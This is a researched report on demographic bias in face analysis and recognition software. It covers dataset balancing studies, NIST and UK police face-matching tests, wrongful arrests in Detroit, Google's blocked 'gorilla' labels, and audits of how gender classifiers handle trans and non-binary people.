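*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied programs that recognise objects or activities in pictures of people. In one collection of pictures, women appeared cooking twice as often as men. A program trained on that collection predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

To measure such effects across all activities, the researchers trained a second program to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman from nothing but the first program's predictions. Pure guessing would be right half the time. They compared its success with what would be possible if the first program made the same number of mistakes but made them at random:

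amplification = success with the program's predictions − success with equally accurate predictions whose errors are random

With the full collection of 24,301 training pictures, the second program was right 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for random errors, an amplification of 20.5 points. The researchers then removed pictures until each activity showed as many men as women, leaving 7,342 of each. This did not reduce the amplification, which was now 21.6 points (74.8 per cent compared with 53.2 per cent).

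Part of the 20 points may come from how the researchers measured them. The second program saw the first one's detailed scores, but the comparison used yes-or-no labels, which contain less information. This difference was the same before and after balancing, however, so it does not explain why balancing failed to help.

Wang and colleagues think the amplification comes from details that are not labelled. If the pictures show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children appear more often with women and also more often in kitchens, a program can use children as a sign of cooking. It will then predict cooking too often for women. Nobody can balance a data set for every such detail, because most have no label. The researchers got better results from a training method that penalises a program for keeping information about gender. It cut the amplification by 53 to 67 per cent and reduced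 accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. A gender classifier could not use this method, because it has to predict gender.

#### Women and men in face matching

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, ran a similar experiment on face matching, which is usually less accurate for women than for men. They made seven versions of each of two large collections of faces: the complete collection, one with equal numbers of women and men, and five smaller ones of equal size that ranged from all women to all men. Training on each version with three methods produced 42 programs. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs of photos of the same person that a program accepted when its threshold let through only 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people.

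Training on the sets with equal numbers of men and women still gave higher accuracy for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the smaller sets, accuracy for men was highest after all-male training in 20 of 24 cases, but accuracy for women was highest after all-female training in only 6. For the most accurate combination of data and method, the gap between men and women was smallest when 75 per cent of the training data showed women, though that mixture did not generally give the best results for either group.

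Balancing the training data did help with one of the weaker combinations of image collection and training method. When the researchers removed the surplus men, accuracy on pictures of African American women rose from 70.1 to 84.8 per cent, and the gap between men and women shrank from 21 to 10 percentage points. With the strongest combination, accuracy was above 99.5 per cent for each gender on both the complete and the balanced data, so balancing could add little. Using a better collection and training method improved accuracy for women more than equalising the numbers of men and women did.

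In an earlier study, *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, the same group (Albiero, K.S. and colleagues, 2020) looked for other causes of the difference. They found that it persisted among faces that had neutral expressions, among faces that did not tilt up or down, and after they excluded pictures in which hair or a hat covered part of the forehead. The software rated pictures of the same woman as less similar than pictures of the same man, and pictures of different women as more similar than pictures of different men. Adding more pictures of women to the training data does not necessarily change either pattern.

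These experiments do not rule out a shortage of data as a cause of the Gender Shades errors, because none of them tested this directly by training a gender classifier with different numbers of darker-skinned women. They do show that the number of people in a data set is a poor guide to whether it is good enough. A company could add thousands of pictures of Black women and still have few of women who have short hair, wear no make-up or are over 60. Muthukumar and colleagues recommend data that vary by profession, culture and income as well as ethnicity. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) warns that even carefully selected data sets work poorly for groups such as dark-skinned women, and that developers also need to change the training method.

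### Whose faces fill the data sets

To address the shortage of varied face data, IBM offered researchers a collection of about a million pictures, called Diversity in Faces, in January 2019. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), IBM took the images from a public collection called YFCC100M, used software to estimate each person's gender and age, and added measurements of the face. The labels could therefore contain the same kind of errors that the collection was meant to help correct.

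The pictures came from the photo-sharing website Flickr, where their owners had published them under licences that allowed reuse. Those owners could not have agreed to a use in face recognition that they did not know about. Often the photographer, rather than the person pictured, had chosen the licence. A copyright licence sets out who may copy an image, but it does not show that the person in it agreed to let a company measure their face.

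Raji, Gebru and colleagues examined this conflict in *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on the ethics of face recognition audits. Representing a group better requires more pictures of its members, which puts them at greater risk if someone leaks the pictures or uses them for surveillance. The burden is heaviest for people whose faces are scarce, since each of them is more useful to a collector. *Saving Face* also warns that companies may fix errors only for the groups and tasks that an audit tests. This is a criticism of the team's own earlier work, which had tested one task and four groups.

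Sony's researchers tried to avoid the problem of consent with a benchmark called FHIBE, which they published in Nature in November 2025. It contains about 10,000 photographs of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries. Sony paid the participants, told them how researchers would use the pictures and let them withdraw later. Participants also stated their own pronouns and ancestry, whereas the Gender Shades auditors had judged gender and skin type from names and appearance. When Sony's researchers tested existing programs, some were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", partly because these people's hairstyles varied more. This result, which comes from photographs of real people, supports the earlier findings about hair.

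FHIBE is a small collection meant for testing. Muthukumar and colleagues used about 16 times as many celebrity pictures to train a single simple classifier. Matias and colleagues point out that the licences of two other collections with detailed skin tone labels forbid training on them. To offer a set of faces that anyone may train on, they had to combine older collections, including one of celebrities and one that draws partly on YFCC100M. In 2026, developers can therefore measure bias more easily than they can correct it if they use only the faces of people who agreed to such use.

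### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Gender classifiers now do well on clear photographs of real people. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that a free classifier was 97 per cent accurate on a standard set of portraits. The classifier was trained on FairFace, a collection designed to balance racial groups.

General models that can answer questions about pictures reach similar accuracy without being built for the task. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on two collections of recordings. Google's Gemini was right for 96.7 per cent of people in the first collection and 97.5 per cent in the second, and its smaller open model Gemma for 98.8 and 94.4 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen scored 95.9 and 95.0 per cent. Microsoft's Phi scored 95.4 per cent on the first collection but only 48.8 per cent on the second.

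A picture's crop also matters. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested nine open models on 1,988 FairFace pictures with equal numbers of women and men from seven racial groups. They gave each model a tight crop, mostly of the face, and a looser one with more of the surroundings. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Women, tight crop | Men, tight crop | Women, loose crop | Men, loose crop |
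|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 93.1% | 94.1% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| LLaDA-V | 73.1% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| MMaDA | 68.5% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| LaViDa-Dream | 96.7% | 83.2% | 98.0% | 92.2% |

With the loose crop, all nine models were right at least 93.9 per cent of the time, and seven of them were more accurate for women than for men. With the tight crop, MMaDA mislabelled almost a third of the women and LaViDa-Dream a sixth of the men. Some models evidently depend on clues outside the centre of the face, which may include hair and clothing. A model that relies on hair or clothing will tend to mislabel people whose hair or clothes differ from what it learned to associate with their gender, even if its average accuracy is high. The nine models are much smaller than the strongest systems of 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about those systems.

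Older face software can still fail badly on unusual pictures. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested classifiers on faces from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The program DeepFace was right about 68.7 per cent of the faces requested as "happy" women, but only 11.3 per cent of those requested as "unhappy" women. The accuracy of another program, InsightFace, fell from 84.8 to 28.5 per cent. Some of these pictures may not have looked clearly like women to people either. Balakrishnan and colleagues had dealt with this problem by asking people to label every generated face.

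None of these accuracy figures directly updates the Gender Shades result, which concerned darker-skinned women. Atabuzzaman and Thomas report gender accuracy separately for women and men, but not for Black women. Dream-VL, their most accurate model with the loose crop, mislabelled about 27 of the 994 women. Its error rate for Black women would be 2.7 per cent if the errors were spread evenly, but 19 per cent if all 27 were among the 142 Black women in the test. The higher figure is close to Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women in 2017.

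## From labelling gender to identifying people, 2019 to 2026

Software that mistakes a woman for a man may still recognise her in another photograph, so the Gender Shades errors and the later repairs are weak evidence of how reliably police software identifies people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people widely cite two gender classification studies as evidence against face matching, which neither study tested. Their own tests for NIST also found large differences between groups, but in a different pattern.

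### How matching software makes mistakes

Matching software, unlike a gender classifier, has no fixed set of labels to choose from. It converts a face into a list of numbers, compares that list with the list for another face, and returns a similarity score. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold T, the score at which two pictures count as the same person:

- false positive rate at T = pairs of different people who score T or higher ÷ all pairs of different people
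- false negative rate at T = pairs of pictures of one person that score below T ÷ all such pairs

Raising the threshold T reduces false positives and increases false negatives. Most operators use the same threshold for everyone, so if a program gives higher scores to all pairs of faces from one group, that group will have more false positives but fewer false negatives. A test that counted only false negatives would make the software look best for the people it most often confuses with one another. NIST found this pattern in American mugshots, where Black people had the lowest false negative rates but elevated false positive rates.

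### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the comparison to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

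False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and Black and Asian people also had raised rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

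These false positives also occurred in high-quality portraits, so poor photographs do not explain them. Picture quality did affect false negatives. In the hurried photographs taken at border crossings, the software more often failed to recognise people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. If Chinese developers train their software on more East Asian faces, representation bias may contribute to the differences seen in algorithms developed elsewhere, but the study did not test this explanation.

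NIST also tested database searches on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. According to the NIST announcement reproduced by Price (2019) in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, many algorithms produced more false positives for African American women, but the most equitable were also among the most accurate. Grother and colleagues could not detect differences in false positives for some algorithms, including one from the French company Idemia.

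Both sides of the debate over bias cited the study as support. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, emphasised the best algorithms. At one threshold, these wrongly matched people in other groups at most 3 times in 10,000 comparisons, compared with once in 10,000 for white men. Buolamwini called the study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of claims that bias was no longer a problem, quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. The study shows that bias was widespread but avoidable, so it matters a great deal which algorithm an agency buys.

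NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a newer table of group differences in one-to-one matching, last updated on 5 March 2025. The table is probably the source of a comparison that CaraComp, a company that sells face matching, cites from the Federation of American Scientists in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). In that comparison, the system that performed best in March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't show how common the errors were. If the system wrongly matched two of the men once in a million comparisons, it would wrongly match two of the women about once in 2,800.

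### One photograph against 19 million

The difference between 1 and 3 errors in 10,000 looks small, but a database search makes a very large number of comparisons. Suppose that police set a much stricter threshold, which cuts the false positive rate to 1 in 10 million for group A and 3 in 10 million for group B. They then search for someone who is not in the database:

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false positive rate)^(number of photographs)

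| Photographs in the database | Chance, group A | Chance, group B | Average false matches, A | Average false matches, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 25.9% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 19 million | 85.0% | 99.7% | 1.9 | 5.7 |

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). At that size, a false match rate that is higher by 2 in 10 million produces nearly four extra false matches per search.

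The calculation assumes that each comparison is independent and that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person in the photograph. Real databases are mixed, and people are more likely to be confused with others of their own race, sex and age. Grother and colleagues also found that some algorithms have a nearly constant false positive rate in searches, however large the database is. For those algorithms, the calculation overstates the risk of a false positive.

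Investigators often use no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50, even if the right person is not in the database. Someone then has to decide whether any of them is a match. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary in this ability and are often poor at it.

### Two arrests in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The report on the search carried a warning that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She had seen the video but had not witnessed the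 theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

Three years later the city's police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A search using video from a petrol station had returned her 2015 mugshot, and the victim picked the same picture from a line-up. Prosecutors dropped the case about a month later. The New York Times reported both arrests.

In each case the software matched the wrong person, and the police then relied on a line-up that could not properly test the match. The software looks for the face most like the one in the video, so a witness who sees that face among five others can easily make the same mistake. An alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint would have been better evidence because it does not depend on resemblance. The cases show how a false positive can deprive someone of their liberty, which is an allocative harm, but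 two cases are too few to show whether the software was more likely to mismatch Williams and Woodruff because they were Black. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly followed one.

### Limits on sales to police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies from the Gender Shades audits limited their business with the police. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its Rekognition face recognition service. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law regulated it.

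Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in May 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft added a ban on face recognition by US police to the terms of its Azure OpenAI service. These limits have gaps. In 2023 IBM won a contract to build a biometrics platform for the British government that was to include face matching for the police. IBM said this was not the general-purpose software it had given up. In January 2024 a US Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition. The project's stated purpose was to find things such as weapons in images.

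The companies' decisions also did not affect most of the market, because police buy much of their software from specialists. POST, the British Parliament's science research office, names NEC, Cognitec and Idemia as the main suppliers in the UK. The software in Williams's case came from another specialist, DataWorks Plus, so the companies' limits would not have prevented his arrest even if adopted earlier.

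### The test of British police software

In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published the results of a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches for 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and police cadets. The test database held about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

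When the volunteers' own pictures were in the database, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose pictures it had left out, so any match was false. The table gives the share of these searches in each group that returned at least one false match.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
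|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is very imprecise because the rate for white people probably rests on a single false match, but the laboratory found that the difference itself was unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.70 the ratio fell to about 4, but the difference grew from 5 to 39 percentage points. The errors also depended on race and gender together. At 0.80 the rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men.

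These errors directly harm people in the database, whom the police may then investigate, rather than the unknown person in the crime picture. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70 if the people searched for had the same mix of race and gender as the people police arrest. Asian men made up 27 per cent of these matches but only about 7 per cent of the arrests used in the estimate. Part of that excess comes from the test database, which contained as many Asian men as white men. The laboratory also found that the choice of whom to search for can affect the demographic balance of false matches more than the algorithm's bias does.

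The Home Office said that the software found the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use. It also said that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's table, the success rate exceeded 99 per cent only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were already substantial.

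#### The response and the delay

The Home Office replied that trained staff check every possible match, and that it had reissued guidance and bought a new algorithm from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new software made no errors for any group within one range of thresholds. Outside that range, its accuracy again differed between groups. At a stricter threshold, for example, it found 95.3 per cent of Black men but 90.2 per cent of Black women.

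The test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08 per cent, or higher if the searches were not independent. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test. NIST's results offer some reassurance about size, since an earlier Idemia algorithm was among those whose false positive rate hardly depended on it. But most of the volunteers' photographs were clearer than stills from security cameras often are.

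Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that the Home Office received initial findings about the bias in March 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only the week before it complained publicly in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and the company said its updates had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

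Police forces successfully lobbied against a measure that addressed the bias, complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In the laboratory's test, raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match but increased the share of searches that missed the right person from 1 to 8 per cent.

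In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. CaraComp reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted without enough other evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Staff also searched with blurred pictures and pictures of several faces. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument that human checks protect the public from the software's bias.

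According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the new algorithm will not be available to police forces until 2027, nearly three years after the first findings. The government also plans to require independent tests for bias and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. These measures would not satisfy the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Guariglia explains in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) that the group considers even fully accurate face recognition too dangerous for police use.

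## Removing the label instead of correcting it, 2015 to 2026

After the Gender Shades audit, Microsoft, IBM and Face++ released more accurate gender classifiers. Companies have also removed labels instead of correcting them. Google did this in 2015, after its photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas, and both Google and Microsoft later removed gender labels.

### Gorillas in Google Photos

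Google Photos, released in May 2015, sorts people's pictures by what they show. On 28 June that year, the software developer Jacky Alciné found concert pictures of himself and a friend, both Black, under the label "gorillas", as he recalled in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*. Racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, so the label repeated an old insult, but most accuracy measures would count it as no worse than labelling a person a lamp.

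Google apologised, dropped the label and promised "longer-term fixes", according to Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former employees blamed representation bias. They said Google had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees to try the feature before its release.

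Journalists have tested the app twice since then. Wired searched a collection of 40,000 images, and The New York Times searched 44 pictures that included several kinds of primate.

| Search term | Wired, 2018 | New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | nothing | nothing |
| Chimpanzee | nothing | nothing |
| Monkey | nothing | nothing |
| Baboon | found | nothing |
| Orangutan | found | nothing |

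In 2018 Google confirmed that it was blocking the labels "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". By 2023 it had evidently extended the block to other primates, though the app could still find lemurs. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had a similar gap. It returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. The tests are too old to show whether either company still blocks these labels in 2026.

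### What a blocked word leaves in place

Image-labelling software scores a picture against thousands of possible labels and displays those with high scores. A block may do no more than delete a label from the results. Suppose a program displays every label that scores above 0.5, and it gives a photograph of a Black man 0.9 for "gorilla", 0.8 for "animal" and 0.6 for "concert". If "gorilla" is blocked, the program still labels his photograph "animal".

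Something similar may have happened on Apple's phones. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that a Berlin lawyer found pictures of Black people under "Animal" on his iPhone 8. But a white colleague of Kayser-Bril's had found pictures of her children under the same label, so the labeling may have been inaccurate for everyone.

Most users lose little from the block. Someone looking for gorilla photos from a zoo trip can search for "zoo", which found some of the apes in Wired's test. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people rarely need it and a mistake does great harm. Even a very accurate program would make some mistakes on such a large service. Wired put the number of users at 500 million. If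 each of them stored 200 pictures of people, a program that made one error per billion pictures would still mislabel 100.

By that reasoning, Google could never restore the label, because no program makes zero errors. It could instead block the label only in pictures where software finds a human face. But in the Gender Shades portraits, most of the faces the programs missed belonged to darker-skinned people, so this safeguard would fail most often for the people it was meant to protect.

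Google said that it had improved its technology and diversified its images, but users could not check this because the app no longer gave the blocked labels. The New York Times also gave Google Lens, an image-search tool, a picture of a gorilla. Lens did not name the animal, but it returned photographs of other gorillas, so it can probably recognise one. The block makes it hard, however, to test whether Lens would mistake a Black person for a gorilla.

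Blocking words in one app also doesn't fix a company's other products. Years after the incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Google corrected the problem before release. Collecting more varied pictures can cause harm too. In 2019, contractors whom Google had hired to scan more dark-skinned faces for a phone feature reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

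### Whether a photograph can show gender

A picture of a gorilla has a correct label that better software could supply. Os Keyes argues that gender classification cannot work this way for transgender (trans) people, whose gender differs from what others expect based on their sex assigned at birth. Some trans people are women or men, while others are non-binary, meaning neither category fits them.

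Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, analysed 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences on pattern recognition. Keyes checked each one for three assumptions about gender:

- 55 papers (94.8 per cent) treated gender as binary, with two categories and no others.
- 42 papers (72.4 per cent) treated it as immutable, so that a person cannot change it.
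- 35 papers (60.3 per cent) treated it as physiological, or visible in the body. Among papers that focused on gender, the share was 82.1 per cent.

Most of the other papers did not discuss these points. The figure for immutability is the least certain, because Keyes often had to infer the assumption. In one paper, the researchers wrote about a face tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes counted this as assuming immutability because the researchers had not considered that the person might be trans. The figure for binary gender is more certain, because sorting everyone into two groups plainly assumes that gender is binary.

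Developers have added trans people to their training data, and Keyes accepts that this produces systems that include them. But these systems still use appearance to assign each person a gender from a fixed list. Keyes argues that people's own knowledge of their gender should take priority, so a trans-inclusive system that assigns gender without consent is "a contradiction in terms". Keyes advises designers not to build or use the technology.

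Some researchers have proposed systems that alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a toilet. Keyes warns that a false alarm could lead to a confrontation with security staff or the police. In a milder case, some ticket machines in Berlin used gender recognition in March 2019 to give women a discount for International Women's Day, VentureBeat reported. A woman the machine labelled male would have missed the discount, which is a small allocative harm.

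The dispute depends partly on what the label means. If "female" means that most strangers would take the person for a woman, software can be right, and better data can make it right more often. If it means that the person is a woman, the software's output is only a guess. AWS's *Gender*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, takes the first view and tells customers not to use the predictions to determine anyone's gender identity. But a ticket machine that uses the label to set fares still charges each passenger according to the prediction.

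### Seven hashtags and four services

Keyes called for an audit that used pictures of trans people. For *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker collected 2,450 public Instagram pictures, 350 for each of seven hashtags people had used on their own posts. They kept only clear pictures of a single face and ran them through four commercial gender classifiers. The table shows the share of pictures each service classified correctly.

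| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the services mislabelled 1.7 per cent of the pictures tagged #woman and 29.5 per cent of those tagged #transman. The 38 per cent error rate for trans men that VentureBeat later reported was for Amazon alone, the least accurate of the four. Microsoft made no errors on #woman, but it may have been tested on fewer pictures than the other services, because the paper lists only 100 for it.

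Each service offered only two labels, so the researchers counted every picture under the last three hashtags as an error, which explains the zeros. A two-label classifier gives an answer even when it has almost no basis for one. In a preliminary trial, Clarifai's classifier scored a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male.

Whether testers include people for whom no label is correct makes a large difference to the overall accuracy. IBM's service classified 1,266 pictures correctly:

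- accuracy on the first four hashtags = 1,266 ÷ 1,400 = 90.4 per cent
- accuracy on all seven = 1,266 ÷ 2,450 = 51.7 per cent
- highest possible accuracy on all seven with two labels = 1,400 ÷ 2,450 = 57.1 per cent

Neither of IBM's figures estimates its accuracy for the general population, because the researchers made the seven groups equal in size. More training pictures might bring the first figure close to 100 per cent, but they could not raise the second above 57.1 per cent.

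The results for trans women and trans men are less clear. The hashtags overlap, since a trans man may tag his picture #man, and the people who posted under them are not a random sample. The services may also make some of the same errors as strangers. Three of them mislabelled a trans woman who had written that someone in a shop had just called her "sir". Software that repeats this mistake can still hurt her, and a company can use it on far more people than a shop assistant meets.

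Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that companies label visible features, such as a beard or make-up, instead of gender. A cosmetics advertiser would then reach everyone who wears make-up, including men. The researchers also warn against training software to recognise trans people, because a hostile government could use it to find them.

### The auditors' reply

Auditors had to know which people in the test were women to discover that classifiers failed darker-skinned women. The Gender Shades audit used binary labels, and so did Scheuerman and colleagues when they calculated accuracy for trans women and men. They acknowledge that ignoring gender in a data set can allow gender bias to persist. When an application needs to know people's gender, they recommend asking people to state it themselves.

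Auditors need gender labels for the people in a test, but they can get them without a company selling a program that assigns gender to strangers. Sony, for example, asked the people in its FHIBE benchmark for their pronouns. Researchers who study image search cannot ask the people pictured, so Pew's researchers had to train a classifier to label them. Such a study can measure only perceived gender. This is useful for studying the impression a page of pictures gives its viewers, but it cannot show how many non-binary people appear.

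### Correct labels that describe women and men differently

Software can still describe women and men differently after the words "woman" and "man" are removed. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision, which labels the contents of pictures, before Google removed its gender labels (*Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, 2020). They used official portraits of members of the US Congress elected in 2016, who all had the same job, wore business clothes and faced the camera. They also collected pictures the politicians had posted on Twitter and paid people to check the labels on 9,250 of them.

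| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Labels about the body or physical traits, per portrait | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Labels about occupation, per portrait | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| People whom the software detected in the portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| People whom the software detected in the Twitter pictures | 25.8% | 45.3% |

The first two rows are estimates that account for party, race and age. Cloud Vision labelled Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard a "television presenter" with "black hair", and Senator Steve Daines an "official" and "businessperson". "Television presenter" was the only occupation it gave to women more often than to men. It also labelled some congresswomen "girl".

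The people who checked the Twitter pictures generally agreed with Google's labels, which means the service had high precision (also called PPV).

Precision says nothing about which correct labels the software leaves out. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men all have visible hair and all hold office, and that a program displays one label for each. It displays "hair" for 80 of the women and "official" for the other 20, and does the reverse for the men. Every label is correct, so precision is 100 per cent for both groups and the error gap is zero. To find the bias, an auditor has to compare how often the program mentions something that is present in both groups' pictures:

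rate for "hair" = people labelled "hair" ÷ people with visible hair

The rate is 80 per cent for the women and 20 per cent for the men. By the researchers' count, women in the real portraits were about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. Yet Cloud Vision gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and very few of the men.

The Gender Shades audit did not need this comparison, because each classifier assigned a gender to every face it detected. Cloud Vision instead returned an average of about five labels per picture, chosen from thousands. An auditor who examined only those labels would also miss the women the software did not detect.

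Accuracy checks do catch some other stereotyped labels. Amazon's software labelled some congresswomen "teen" and "kid", although nobody in the portraits was under 34. Microsoft's software added the labels "cake" and "kitchen" to portraits that contained neither.

Schwemmer and colleagues point out that biased labels could also mislead researchers. About 5 per cent of the pictures that congresswomen posted on Twitter were labelled "girl", compared with 1.5 per cent of those that congressmen posted. A political scientist might conclude that congresswomen post more pictures of children, when some of the "girls" may be the congresswomen themselves.

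### What Google and Microsoft withdrew

In February 2020 Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" in Cloud Vision with terms such as "person". It told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cited its principle of avoiding unfair bias. Scheuerman welcomed the decision. Google gave up less than its competitors would have, since Cloud Vision had never included a separate gender classifier for faces. The change did not by itself prevent labels such as "hairstyle" from appearing more often for women.

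On 21 June 2022, Microsoft said that it would retire features of its face service that "purport to infer emotional states and identity attributes", including gender and age. New customers lost access that day, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. Fortune (2022) reported that Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that AI systems must be "appropriate solutions to the problems they are designed to solve".

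By then Microsoft had already corrected most of the classifier's errors on darker-skinned women. The company said it was concerned about misuse, including "stereotyping, discrimination, or unfair denial of services". Greater accuracy would not remove that danger and could make discrimination more effective. Unlike Google, Microsoft did not say that software cannot infer gender from appearance, and it planned to keep using the retired features in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people.

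Microsoft withdrew less than it had announced. According to its *Face Detection Operations*, the company has retired the labels for emotion and gender, but customers with a "responsible use case" can still request those for age, smile, hair, facial hair and make-up.

### Gender labels in 2026

Other companies still sell gender classification. In mid-2026 AWS listed gender among the face attributes available from its Rekognition service. Face++'s *Face Attributes* offered it too, so at least two of the five companies in the second Gender Shades audit still had such a product. Tencent Cloud's *DetectFace*, updated in May 2026, returns gender and a beauty rating. Alibaba Cloud described a similar service in June 2025.

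Companies also differ in how they describe the label. Hive's *Demographic Attributes* says that its classifier detects "perceived gender" and does not predict identity. The classifier has a third label, "other_gender", but only for non-human faces and faces whose gender it cannot distinguish. It would probably still label a non-binary person with a beard "male".

General AI models can also answer the question. Google's Gemini and several open models did so in the 2026 accuracy tests, six years after Google said that appearance does not reveal gender. These tests do not show how often a consumer chatbot would decline to answer, or what it would say about a trans person.

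Google could remove "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision by deleting them from a fixed set of labels. A general-purpose model answers in ordinary language, so a company that wanted the same result would have to filter the model's answers or train it to decline questions about a person's gender.

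## Testing whether search engines fixed the problem, 2021 to 2026

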